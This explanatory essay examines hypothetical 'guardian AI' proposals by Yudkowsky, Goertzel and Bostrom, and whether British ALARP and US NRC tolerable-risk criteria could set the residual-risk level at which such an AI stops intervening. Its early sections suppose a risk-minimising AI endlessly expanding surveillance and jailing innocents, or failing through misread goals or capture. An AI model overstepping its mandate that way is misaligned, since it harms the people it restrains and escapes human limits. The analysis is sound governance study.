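# Tolerable-risk criteria from nuclear and industrial safety as models for a guardian AI's risk threshold

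## What is a guardian AI, and why would it need an acceptable level of risk?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI system whose limited mandate is to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone. Proposals for something like it go back to at least 2001. They respond to the worry that technology is enabling smaller and smaller groups to cause greater destruction, and that ordinary police and regulators can't keep up with the pace of this change.

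A guardian might greatly lower the chance of catastrophe, but it couldn't eliminate it. Its builders would therefore have to set a level of remaining risk at which it must stop intervening. This level is the guardian threshold. Regulators of nuclear reactors and chemical plants have used such levels for decades. What threshold would their criteria give a guardian? And do the assumptions, evidence and authority behind those criteria still hold when the possible loss is civilization?

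### The proposals

An early version of a guardian AI appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design study for a benevolent superintelligence. In his "Sysop Scenario" (from "system operator"), a single AI becomes the underlying operating system of the whole solar system. Yudkowsky reached this idea by considering the alternative, in which each new superintelligence runs its own community and people choose where to live. Even if most of these AIs are good, new ones keep arriving, and sooner or later one of them attacks and absorbs everyone who isn't already protected by another AI. If defence is stronger than attack, a ruler could torture his subjects and no outsider could stop him.

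One system underneath all the communities removes both problems, since it steps in whenever someone tries to create and abuse another sentient being. Yudkowsky wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", and he hoped nobody would notice the system the rest of the time. In his example, a man can do what he likes with the matter he owns, but he gets an error message if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. Yudkowsky offered all this as a personal opinion that better predictions could overturn. The blog post *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) traces his later move from the Sysop to urging a global ban on superintelligence.

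The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest machine, the "AI Nanny", in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold off the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people change the world beyond prediction, until people have worked out what sort of Singularity they want. (Goertzel's 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that holds it off forever.) The nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and it has a strong inhibition against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Some of its other goals, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary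 death and scarcity, go well beyond a guardian's mandate, but without them it would be close to a guardian.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes in detail the work a guardian AI would do, though it doesn't propose one. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest disputes between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

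Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A society in that position would need to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He sketches a system that might do this, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. A guardian AI would in effect do the officers' job as well. Bostrom does not say whether such a system would be worth having, and his argument supports only a narrow capacity, covering acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns.

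Goertzel limits how long his AI nanny would operate but doesn't specify a level of risk at which its work would be done. Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" and, where a single malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, "virtually perfect reliability". Even the second standard allows some risk of failure, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

### Why "as unlikely as possible" has no stopping point

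The obvious instruction, to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, may not tell a guardian AI when to stop intervening. Let r(x) be the yearly chance of catastrophe that remains after an amount x of intervention. If more intervention always lowers r, however slightly, then r has no minimum, and the instruction gives no x at which to stop. This problem can arise even if the AI is neither malicious nor stupid.

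Some risk usually remains after every precaution. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the government could ban research in nuclear physics, but some of the students it shut out would guess the secret. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Enforcement would then require paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Each of these steps would occasionally save a city, but even all of them together would leave some chance of losing another.

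Meanwhile, each successive cut in risk achieves less. An Open University teaching text illustrates this by counting a risk of 1 in 1,000 as 100 units. A tenfold cut, to 1 in 10,000, removes 90 units. The next tenfold cut removes 9, and the one after that removes less than 1, which the text describes as probably insignificant. But a system instructed to minimise risk would still have reason to make that last cut.

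The burden on people needn't shrink along with the gains. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone whom unreliable indicators give a greater than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people who barely exceed that threshold, the state would imprison about 99 innocents for each real plotter. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, it would imprison about 9,999 for each plotter among those who barely exceed it. The lower threshold would prevent more attacks, so an AI instructed to minimise risk would choose it, and would choose an even lower one if it could.

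A guardian's mandate also requires it to leave people alone. That gives it two instructions that conflict every day, and something has to settle how much of one it may trade for the other. Goertzel's two safeguards don't settle this. His 200-year limit, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary, ends the guardianship but doesn't restrict what the guardian may do on any given day before then. The rule about majorities helps more, but a frightened majority will accept severe measures. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

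The builders could also assign a penalty to interference and have the guardian weigh it against the risk removed. British safety law does something like this with ALARP, the duty to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Or the builders can set an acceptable level of risk.

### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in people and organisations, coined the word "satisficing" for picking an option that is good enough, meaning that it meets a chosen standard, instead of looking for the best one. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* gives the example of a shopper who sets an "aspiration level", looks through the goods, and stops at something that reaches it.

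Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the formal version. A man selling his house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon assigns each outcome a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, and the seller looks for an action whose possible outcomes all have the value 1. This scale treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equal, even though the seller would prefer $25,000. Simon defends it by noting that offers may come one at a time, so that the seller must take or refuse each before he sees the next. He adds that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, the two-valued scale may be a fair approximation of his preferences. The method can also save a great deal of effort. In two chess positions that Simon tried, searching for clearly good lines cut about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations to fewer than a hundred.

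Simon's rule requires every possible outcome of the chosen action to be satisfactory. No action open to a guardian would meet that requirement, because a catastrophe remains possible whatever the guardian does. For a guardian, "satisfactory" therefore has to apply to probabilities instead of outcomes. A state of the world counts as good enough when the yearly chance of catastrophe is at or below the threshold.

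Simon also notes that his procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If a guardian's threshold is too strict, no measure meets it and the guardian never stops, just as if it had been told to minimise risk. If several measures meet the threshold, satisficing alone doesn't choose between tighter control of a few laboratories and a camera round every neck. Builders would have to add that the guardian takes the least intrusive measure that suffices, and does nothing more once the risk is below the threshold. The threshold would then limit the guardian's power as well as set its target.

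A guardian would also stop for a different reason. Simon's seller stops because searching is costly and his ability to calculate is limited. A guardian might have calculating power to spare, but it would stop for the sake of the people it would otherwise watch and restrain.

### The risk that remains and the risk that the guardian adds

So far, "risk" has meant residual risk, the danger from pathogens, bombs and rogue machines that remains despite the guardian's work. But the guardian is also a source of danger. It might misread its goals, or someone who wants to rule through it might gain control of it.

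Bostrom and Goertzel both admit that their proposals carry risks of their own. Bostrom warns that building the means of "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them, and that a world government would be a single point of failure, though he adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Goertzel concedes that his nanny "would not be a risk-free endeavor". He answers only "Oops" when he imagines a critic asking what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw just after launch.

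Researchers disagree about how large this added risk would be. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems that a fully friendly superintelligence poses. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier to build, since it doesn't have to keep its goals intact while rewriting itself into something vastly more intelligent. This answers part of the objection, but developers would still have to state the goals correctly in the first place, which Goertzel calls a tough problem without a perfect solution.

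The residual risk per year, r, is easy to confuse with g, the yearly risk that the guardian itself adds. When both are small, the total risk is roughly r + g, but the guardian threshold limits only r. Suppose the guardian stops at r = 1 in a million, while its own yearly chance of going catastrophically wrong is 1 in 10,000. The total is then about 101 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the guardian. Tightening the threshold further would barely reduce the total, and could increase it if the extra surveillance and force made a failure or a seizure of power more likely. If b is the yearly risk without any guardian, having one lowers the total only when r + g is less than b. Part of g doesn't fit a yearly figure, because humanity takes on the risk of a flaw in the original design only once, when it switches the system on.

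### Units of risk

Safety engineers usually state risks as probabilities per year and compare them in powers of ten, so one chance in 10,000 per year is written as 10<sup>-4</sup> and one in a million as 10<sup>-6</sup>. A yearly risk that looks small can become substantial over a long period. Over Goertzel's 200 years, a steady risk of 10<sup>-3</sup> per year gives about an 18 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, 10<sup>-4</sup> gives about 2 per cent, and 10<sup>-6</sup> gives about 0.02 per cent.

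Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills one particular person, exposed to it in a stated way. Societal risk is the chance per year of accidents that kill many people at once. Regulators want both measures because individual risk doesn't show how many people could die at once. For example, a city of a million people might face two hazards. One kills a single resident every year, at random. The other is a plant that kills nobody in a normal year but has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an explosion that kills the whole city. Each resident runs the same individual risk from both, 10<sup>-6</sup> per year. Expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number it would kill, are also the same, at one per year, so only a measure of societal risk distinguishes the two hazards.

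For a catastrophe that kills everyone, individual risk is the probability of the catastrophe. But with about eight billion people alive, a yearly chance of 10<sup>-6</sup> means 8,000 expected deaths per year, even though the actual number would be zero in almost every year.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), insists in its document on nuclear power stations that "tolerability" does not mean "acceptability". People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, on condition that somebody monitors it and reduces it where that is reasonable. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that regulators normally require no further action to reduce it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended this framework beyond nuclear power. HSE reports that those it consulted accepted the framework as universally applicable, though they were thinking of workplaces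 and industrial plants.

The safety consultants Burnup and Smith describe the usual layout as an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom, and a middle region where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. A guardian that stopped at the upper boundary would leave people with risks that a British factory owner would still have to reduce where reasonably practicable. If it continued to the lower boundary, it would keep intervening throughout the middle region, where regulators ask whether the next precaution is worth its cost.

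## How do ALARP and individual risk limits work?

The operator of a British plant has two rules to follow. The first is an individual risk limit, a level of risk that nobody should have to bear, whatever the benefit. The second, ALARP, requires the operator to keep adding precautions, with no fixed target level of risk, until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Court of Appeal set out this cost test in 1949, and the numbers that separate the three regions of risk came almost forty years later. The builders of a guardian AI could borrow either rule, or both.

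### From a mine to a general duty

*Edwards v National Coal Board* concerned a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board could avoid liability by showing that making the roadway safe had not been "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith interpreted this phrase to mean that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE quotes his interpretation in guidance for its staff.

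This test favours safety in two ways. A precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory, because only a gross disproportion excuses the owner. The owner also has to prove the disproportion, so the miner's family doesn't have to disprove it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that employers must adopt every measure except those that would demand a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, so they aren't really balancing costs and benefits.

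The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 turned the test into a general duty. It requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and breaching this duty is a criminal offence. HSE applies the same tests to this phrase as to ALARP. The duty falls on whoever controls the work, known as the duty-holder. The Act sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain.

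The figures grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE did so in 1988 and invited comments. Michael Barnes examined the guidelines during the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, and HSE took account of his findings in its revised text, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE recalls that before Layfield, many experts thought risk figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public, and some said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

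### Why there are three bands

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the nuclear scheme to other industries in 2001, HSE explains the bands as a mixture of three simpler rules, each of which fails when used alone. A regulator could give everyone a right to a certain level of protection and forbid any greater risk, but in practice this often means planning for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost. It could instead compare the cost of each precaution with its benefit, but that sets no upper limit on the risk to someone who is expensive to protect. Or it could demand the most advanced technology everywhere, but then furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

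The framework applies the right to protection to the highest risks and the cost comparison to lower ones, with good practice as a minimum throughout. In the unacceptable region, the duty-holder must reduce the risk or stop the activity, even if that means going out of business. HSE allows a few exceptions, such as emergency crews who run very high risks for a short time to save lives. In the tolerable region, the closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more the duty-holder must be ready to spend for a given reduction in risk.

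### Where the numbers came from

The boundaries between the bands are levels of individual risk. HSE justified each of them by comparison with risks that people already ran.

For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE looked at the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as coalface mining, offshore oil work and roofing, and concluded that this was about the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. HSE admits that gaps in the statistics make these risks hard to estimate. The limit reflects roughly how dangerous the worst parts of British industry were around 1990. It doesn't show that the workers thought the danger worthwhile or had safer jobs to go to.

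The limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. HSE thought it clear that a plant's neighbours shouldn't have to tolerate more than a tenth of the maximum for workers, but it gave no calculation for the factor of ten. After arriving at the limit, HSE checked it against the average person's yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident, which happened to be the same.

Barnes had wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because it judged that they could broadly achieve it. It expected a handful of people living nearby might still face a risk slightly above the benchmark. Barnes had also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant shouldn't exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends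 on whether the company includes temporary staff and people who never go near radiation.

The lower boundary, 1 in a million, is meant to be a risk that doesn't worry people or change how they behave, provided that they gain something from it and somebody takes proper precautions. HSE compared it with the chance of being electrocuted at home, which is about the same, and with the chance of dying in traffic, which is about a hundred times higher. In 2001 HSE added a comparison with the total risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million increases that total by one part in 10,000.

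Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000, the average risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related trades, 1 in 14,564 in mining and offshore oil and gas, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. People in the most dangerous jobs face higher risks than these averages, but HSE says the limits "rarely bite". Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from ALARP.

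Anyone applying these numbers must also decide whose risk to calculate. HSE normally uses hypothetical people whose habits expose them heavily to the hazard. For a nuclear plant, these might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats as much of the affected local food as anyone plausibly could, and someone who stands where exposure is highest throughout a release. Using hypothetical people also prevents an employer from appearing to reduce individual risk by regularly dismissing workers and hiring others, so that each is exposed only briefly.

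Dutch planning rules limit the yearly individual risk that a hazardous plant may impose on homes, schools and hospitals to 1 in a million. The government based this limit on the natural death rate of children between about 10 and 14, the lowest of any age group. It decided that industry should add no more than 1 per cent to that rate, which was roughly 1 in 10,000 per year when it set the policy.

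The Dutch limit is a hundred times lower than the British limit for the public, but it governs where people may build, and HSE is also stricter about new building. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose, or worse, would exceed 10 in a million, and raises no safety objection if the chance is below 1 in a million. HSE says it is stricter here because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

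After gas extraction caused earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen, the government adopted a risk norm of 1 in 100,000 per year for people in buildings, ten times the level it allows for hazardous plants. Existing homes were harder to deal with because officials couldn't protect people by refusing planning permission. They had to strengthen buildings or reduce gas production. In both countries, the limit depends partly on how much it would cost to meet.

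### How a duty-holder makes an ALARP decision

An ALARP decision begins with good practice, before anyone estimates the risk. HSE expects duty-holders to adopt the precautions in regulations, approved codes of practice and official guidance, and may also consider technical standards and guidance that an industry body has agreed. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the guard must be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. HSE assumes that those who adopted the practice struck the right balance between cost and risk, unless the practice is now out of date. It finds that good practice controls the risk effectively in most cases.

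When good practice isn't enough, or doesn't exist because the hazard is new, the duty-holder has to look for further options. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* reduces this stage to two questions, the first of which is "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" HSE wrote the guidance for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations and has since withdrawn it. To answer the first question, the duty-holder goes through the plant systematically and lists possible measures. HSE expects only a minority of duty-holders to find nothing further to do short of closing the plant.

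The second question is "Why have I not done it?" If a measure looks reasonable on engineering grounds, the duty-holder must either adopt it or show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate. A reasoned argument without figures may be enough when the risk is low, but HSE expects a full quantified assessment near the upper limit.

Where figures are needed, the duty-holder compares the cost of the measure with the value of the harm it would prevent. HSE inspectors examine such comparisons with the help of HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of the same document in the files of Britain's onshore pipeline operators' association, gives the test as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if

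cost ÷ benefit > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor, the number of pounds that the duty-holder must be prepared to spend for each pound of benefit.

The choice of DF is a weak point. The judges in *Edwards* never said what ratio counts as gross. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE assumed that DF in the tolerable region should rise with the risk and be at least 1. A lower value would be biased against safety. HSE mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum, but conceded that how DF changes between those values was "still unclear". In the unacceptable region, DF is in effect infinite because the duty-holder must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE set DF at zero for duty-holders who follow good practice, though it still wanted them to consider obvious and cheap improvements.

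To value the benefits, HSE puts a price on preventing a death, which was about £1 million in 2001 and about £1.65 million in 2008. If an average person would pay £10 to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million for a change that prevents one death on average. HSE stresses that this figure isn't the value of anybody's life. It doubles the figure for deaths from cancer because it believes people would pay more to avoid them.

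The figure has a partly political history. HSE took it from the government's transport department, which proposed £500,000 for road schemes in 1987. That was at the very bottom of the range that research suggested, and the department chose it to avoid too large a jump from its previous value. Companies still use the method, and UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) gives an updated value for each death prevented and new examples.

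The duty-holder may count the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a precaution, and any resulting loss of productivity. The duty-holder may not count the extra cost of a "deluxe" version when a standard one would work as well, or argue that it cannot afford the precaution. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that if a precaution moves risk onto other people, the added risk counts against its benefit. For a guardian AI, this rule would mean subtracting g, the risk that the guardian itself adds, from the risk it removes.

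### A worked example

Suppose that an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people. Engineers put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. The chance of an explosion during that time is about 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit of eliminating the explosion is

20 deaths × 1/4,000 × £2,000,000 = £10,000.

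With a disproportion factor of 10, the duty-holder must spend up to £100,000 to eliminate the risk. That is only £5,000 for each person who might die, because the explosion will probably never happen.

Most measures reduce a risk without eliminating it. Suppose a shut-off system costs £60,000 and would cut the frequency to 1 in a million per year. It removes nine-tenths of the risk, so its benefit is £9,000 and the spending limit is £90,000. The duty-holder must therefore install it. Eliminating the remaining risk would be worth only £1,000, so he can refuse any further measure that costs more than £10,000.

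The stopping point depends heavily on DF. With a factor of 2, the most the duty-holder would have to spend on eliminating the original risk falls from £100,000 to £20,000. Even someone who never left the site would face an individual risk of at most 1 in 100,000 from the explosion, a hundredth of the limit for workers, which suggests a factor well below 10. But the explosion would kill 20 people at once, and HSE requires duty-holders to consider societal risk as well as individual risk when they apply the gross disproportion test.

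The estimated frequency matters just as much. If the explosion is ten times as likely as the engineers think, the limit should be £1 million. Discounting, which gives less weight to future costs and benefits, has a smaller effect here. In 2001 HSE discounted at 6 per cent a year while raising the value of safety by 4 per cent a year to reflect growing incomes. At those rates the benefit would be about £7,900 instead of £10,000.

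An explosion would also destroy property and pollute land. UKOPA pointed out to HSE that the example at the end of HSE's checklist leaves out clean-up costs, although HSE says to include them in other guidance. The spending limit depends on how such losses are counted. If the plant is worth £40 million, removing a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing it is worth another £10,000. In 2001 HSE said to subtract savings of this kind from the cost of the measure, which raises the limit to £110,000. Its later guidance for chemical sites lists the loss of assets among the possible benefits, so the factor of 10 applies to it too, and the limit becomes £200,000.

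The formula can also contradict ordinary judgement. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is "obviously proportionate". If that explosion had the same frequency as the one above, preventing it over 25 years would be worth £75,000. Even with a factor of 10, the duty-holder would not have to spend more than £750,000. HSE acknowledges that decisions are less obvious when the chance of an accident is remote, but most people would probably judge the £1 million by the 150 deaths rather than by their probability. The same problem would arise for a guardian AI whenever it declined to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe.

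### When people mistake the limits for targets

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) say that engineers often apply published risk targets to questions they were not designed to answer. They are safety consultants drawing on their own experience with clients, so their evidence shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. They focus on layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding how reliable a safety system has to be.

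The British limit of 1 in 1,000 a year applies to a worker's total risk of death from everything at work, so the limit for any single accident should be lower. If someone faced ten possible accidents, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing him, his total risk would be about 1 in 100. Stanley and colleagues therefore reduce the limit tenfold for any single accident, to 1 in 10,000. They admit that this is a rule of thumb, since some sites have more than ten serious hazards and some have fewer.

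An individual risk limit should stay the same however many people are in danger, because one worker's risk doesn't depend on how many others are exposed. Some engineers mistakenly divide the limit by the number of people, so that if one person may run a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten people may each run only 1 in a million. A plant that could kill many people at once may well need stricter controls, but those should come from a separate criterion for societal risk.

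Individual risk is also easy to calculate for the wrong person. Stanley and colleagues imagine an accident that would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians. If 30 operators take turns on shift and there are only eight technicians, each operator has a 1 in 5 chance of being among the dead when the accident happens, and each technician has a 1 in 2 chance. A duty-holder who checked only the operators, because more of them would die, could miss a breach of the limit.

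Companies set their own targets for such studies, and these sometimes differ by factors of ten or more between similar plants with similar hazards. As a result, companies may leave some plants without enough protection and spend money on elaborate safety systems that others don't need. For a single accident, Stanley and colleagues suggest that existing plants aim for an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, which is in the middle of the tolerable region. They note that some companies prefer to aim for 1 in a million, partly because they then have less to prove about ALARP. They accept either target as long as the company still shows that the risk is ALARP, a step they think engineers often overlook.

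HSE agrees that meeting a numerical limit doesn't by itself satisfy the legal duty. In 2001 it described its boundaries as guidelines to interpret with common sense, not "rigid benchmarks". A duty-holder whose workers run a risk of 1 in 2,000 is within the limit but still breaks the law if they have left out a reasonably practicable precaution. In 1992 HSE thought it unreasonable to consider further improvements in the broadly acceptable region if they cost anything. By 2001 it said that duty-holders must take reasonably practicable measures at every level of risk, though inspectors wouldn't usually press for them at the lowest.

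A duty-holder who has reached ALARP does not automatically stay there. HSE expects periodic reviews, because new technology can make a precaution cheap enough to be compulsory. Owners of old nuclear reactors must compare them with modern standards and make any improvements that are reasonably practicable for the remaining years of operation. Eventually the inspectors require a reactor to close, or the owner closes it to avoid the expense. Critics think the nuclear industry takes ALARP too far, and the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025 took up that complaint, but the duty still applies however low the risk is.

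## How were numerical safety goals set for nuclear power plants?

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals for the most a nuclear plant should add to the risks Americans already face. The goals also help the regulator decide when to stop asking for further safety improvements, which makes them perhaps the closest industrial counterpart to a guardian AI's risk threshold.

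### Before the goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", but Congress left the regulator to define the phrase. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum". It named no figure, and nobody yet had a method for calculating one. Engineers imagined a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and designed the plant to cope with them. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC's 2025 history, notes that this approach didn't directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?"

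In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it would release. In 1973 the American regulator's staff suggested that accidents giving people a higher radiation dose than the siting rules allowed should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC, proposed the same frequency for much worse accidents, about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

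The Reactor Safety Study introduced a method for estimating such frequencies in 1975, but it didn't address what level of risk was acceptable. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry told the agency to explain its safety objectives better. In May 1979, the advisory committee recommended numerical goals, and the NRC asked it to develop the idea.

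### The rival proposals

The advisory committee produced its trial version in 1980. For each kind of risk, it set an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. It added a cost test for deciding whether to reduce a risk further, under the principle of "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. This scheme closely resembled the three British bands, which HSE published eight years later.

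The committee based some of its numbers on coal. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10<sup>10</sup> kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a year's output from a large reactor. Its upper limit for a nuclear plant was 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, equal to the low end of the coal estimate. Its goal was fewer than two such deaths. Under the cost test, owners would spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death, with some extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once.

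In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed its own goals. A plant should keep its most endangered neighbour's yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000, and should cause fewer than 0.1 deaths per year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. The second figure is much stricter than the committee's goal of two cancer deaths. But the Forum also wanted to limit further spending to $100 per person-rem (a unit of the total radiation dose a population receives), when the figure used in radiation protection was $1,000. The Forum equated its limit with $1 million per life saved, and wanted to apply the cost test only to changes at plants that already had a licence or a construction permit.

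Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, argued that owners had strong reasons to prevent accidents because losing a reactor is so expensive. Protecting that investment may require more safety than protecting the neighbours does. He accepted that owners lack this incentive for equipment that protects the public but not the plant, such as the containment (the strong sealed building around the reactor), so the NRC would still have to require it. His upper bound was a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, about the level people accept in routine living, and his design target was about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards.

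The reactor company General Atomics based its safety goals on the expected length of the whole American nuclear programme. It wanted plants to withstand, without injuring the public, any accident with at least an even chance of happening somewhere during that time. It put the frequency of such accidents at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years. An accident with a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year would have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening over the same period, and General Atomics thought designers could ignore it.

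The advisory committee and the Forum also chose 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, in their case as a goal for accidents that melt or badly damage the core. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures. The Forum wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once every several decades across the expected number of reactors. The three groups reached the same figure by considering what engineers could prove, how often the industry could stand a serious accident, and how long it expected to operate, and none of them derived it from the number of people who might die.

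### From the trial version to the final text

After two public workshops in 1981, the NRC proposed safety goals in February 1982. The proposal contained two qualitative goals and two numerical guidelines for the risk of death. It also included a guideline that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a cost-benefit test that valued each person-rem averted at $1,000.

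In March 1983, the NRC issued a revised version for a two-year trial. The NRC had removed the requirement that risks to society be "as low as reasonably achievable" and restricted the cost-benefit test mainly to plants that failed one of the numerical objectives. A plant that met them all would need no further cost-benefit analysis, which made the objectives closer to a level at which plants could stop reducing risk. During the trial, the NRC would not use the goals in licensing or allow parties to argue about them in its hearings.

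NRC staff then compared the goals with a few past decisions. The decisions were mostly consistent with the goals, though this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions. It also agreed with an NRC steering group that the cancer objective should cover people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50. Averaging over 50 miles would have included many people at very little risk, so the smaller area made the objective stricter.

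The NRC's final statement of August 1986 kept the two qualitative goals and the two numerical objectives for limiting deaths. It dropped the core-melt figure and the cost test, but the NRC soon brought both back in its working guidance.

### The two goals and their numbers

The goal for individuals is that they should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from operating nuclear plants. The goal for society is that the risk from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than that from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

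Two quantitative health objectives show whether a plant meets these goals. The first concerns prompt deaths, which follow soon after a large dose of radiation. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The second is that, for people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

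About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits on the extra risk are therefore

prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, or 5 in 10 million per year;

cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10<sup>-3</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or 2 in a million per year.

Both figures are close to HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, 1 in a million per year. Because they are fractions of other risks, they change when those risks change. If better medicine halved cancer deaths, the cancer objective would become twice as strict without any new decision by the NRC.

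The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective measured individual risk, even though the NRC had introduced it partly to protect society. A plant that just meets the objective causes 0.02 expected deaths per year if 10,000 people live within 10 miles, and two if a million do.

### Why 0.1 per cent?

The NRC gave reasons for choosing a small percentage, but no calculation that leads to 0.1. In its 1986 statement, it wrote that the 0.1 per cent ratio "appropriately reflects" both goals and is low enough for people who live or work near a plant to have no special concern about it. It added that a risk above 0.1 per cent wouldn't necessarily be significant.

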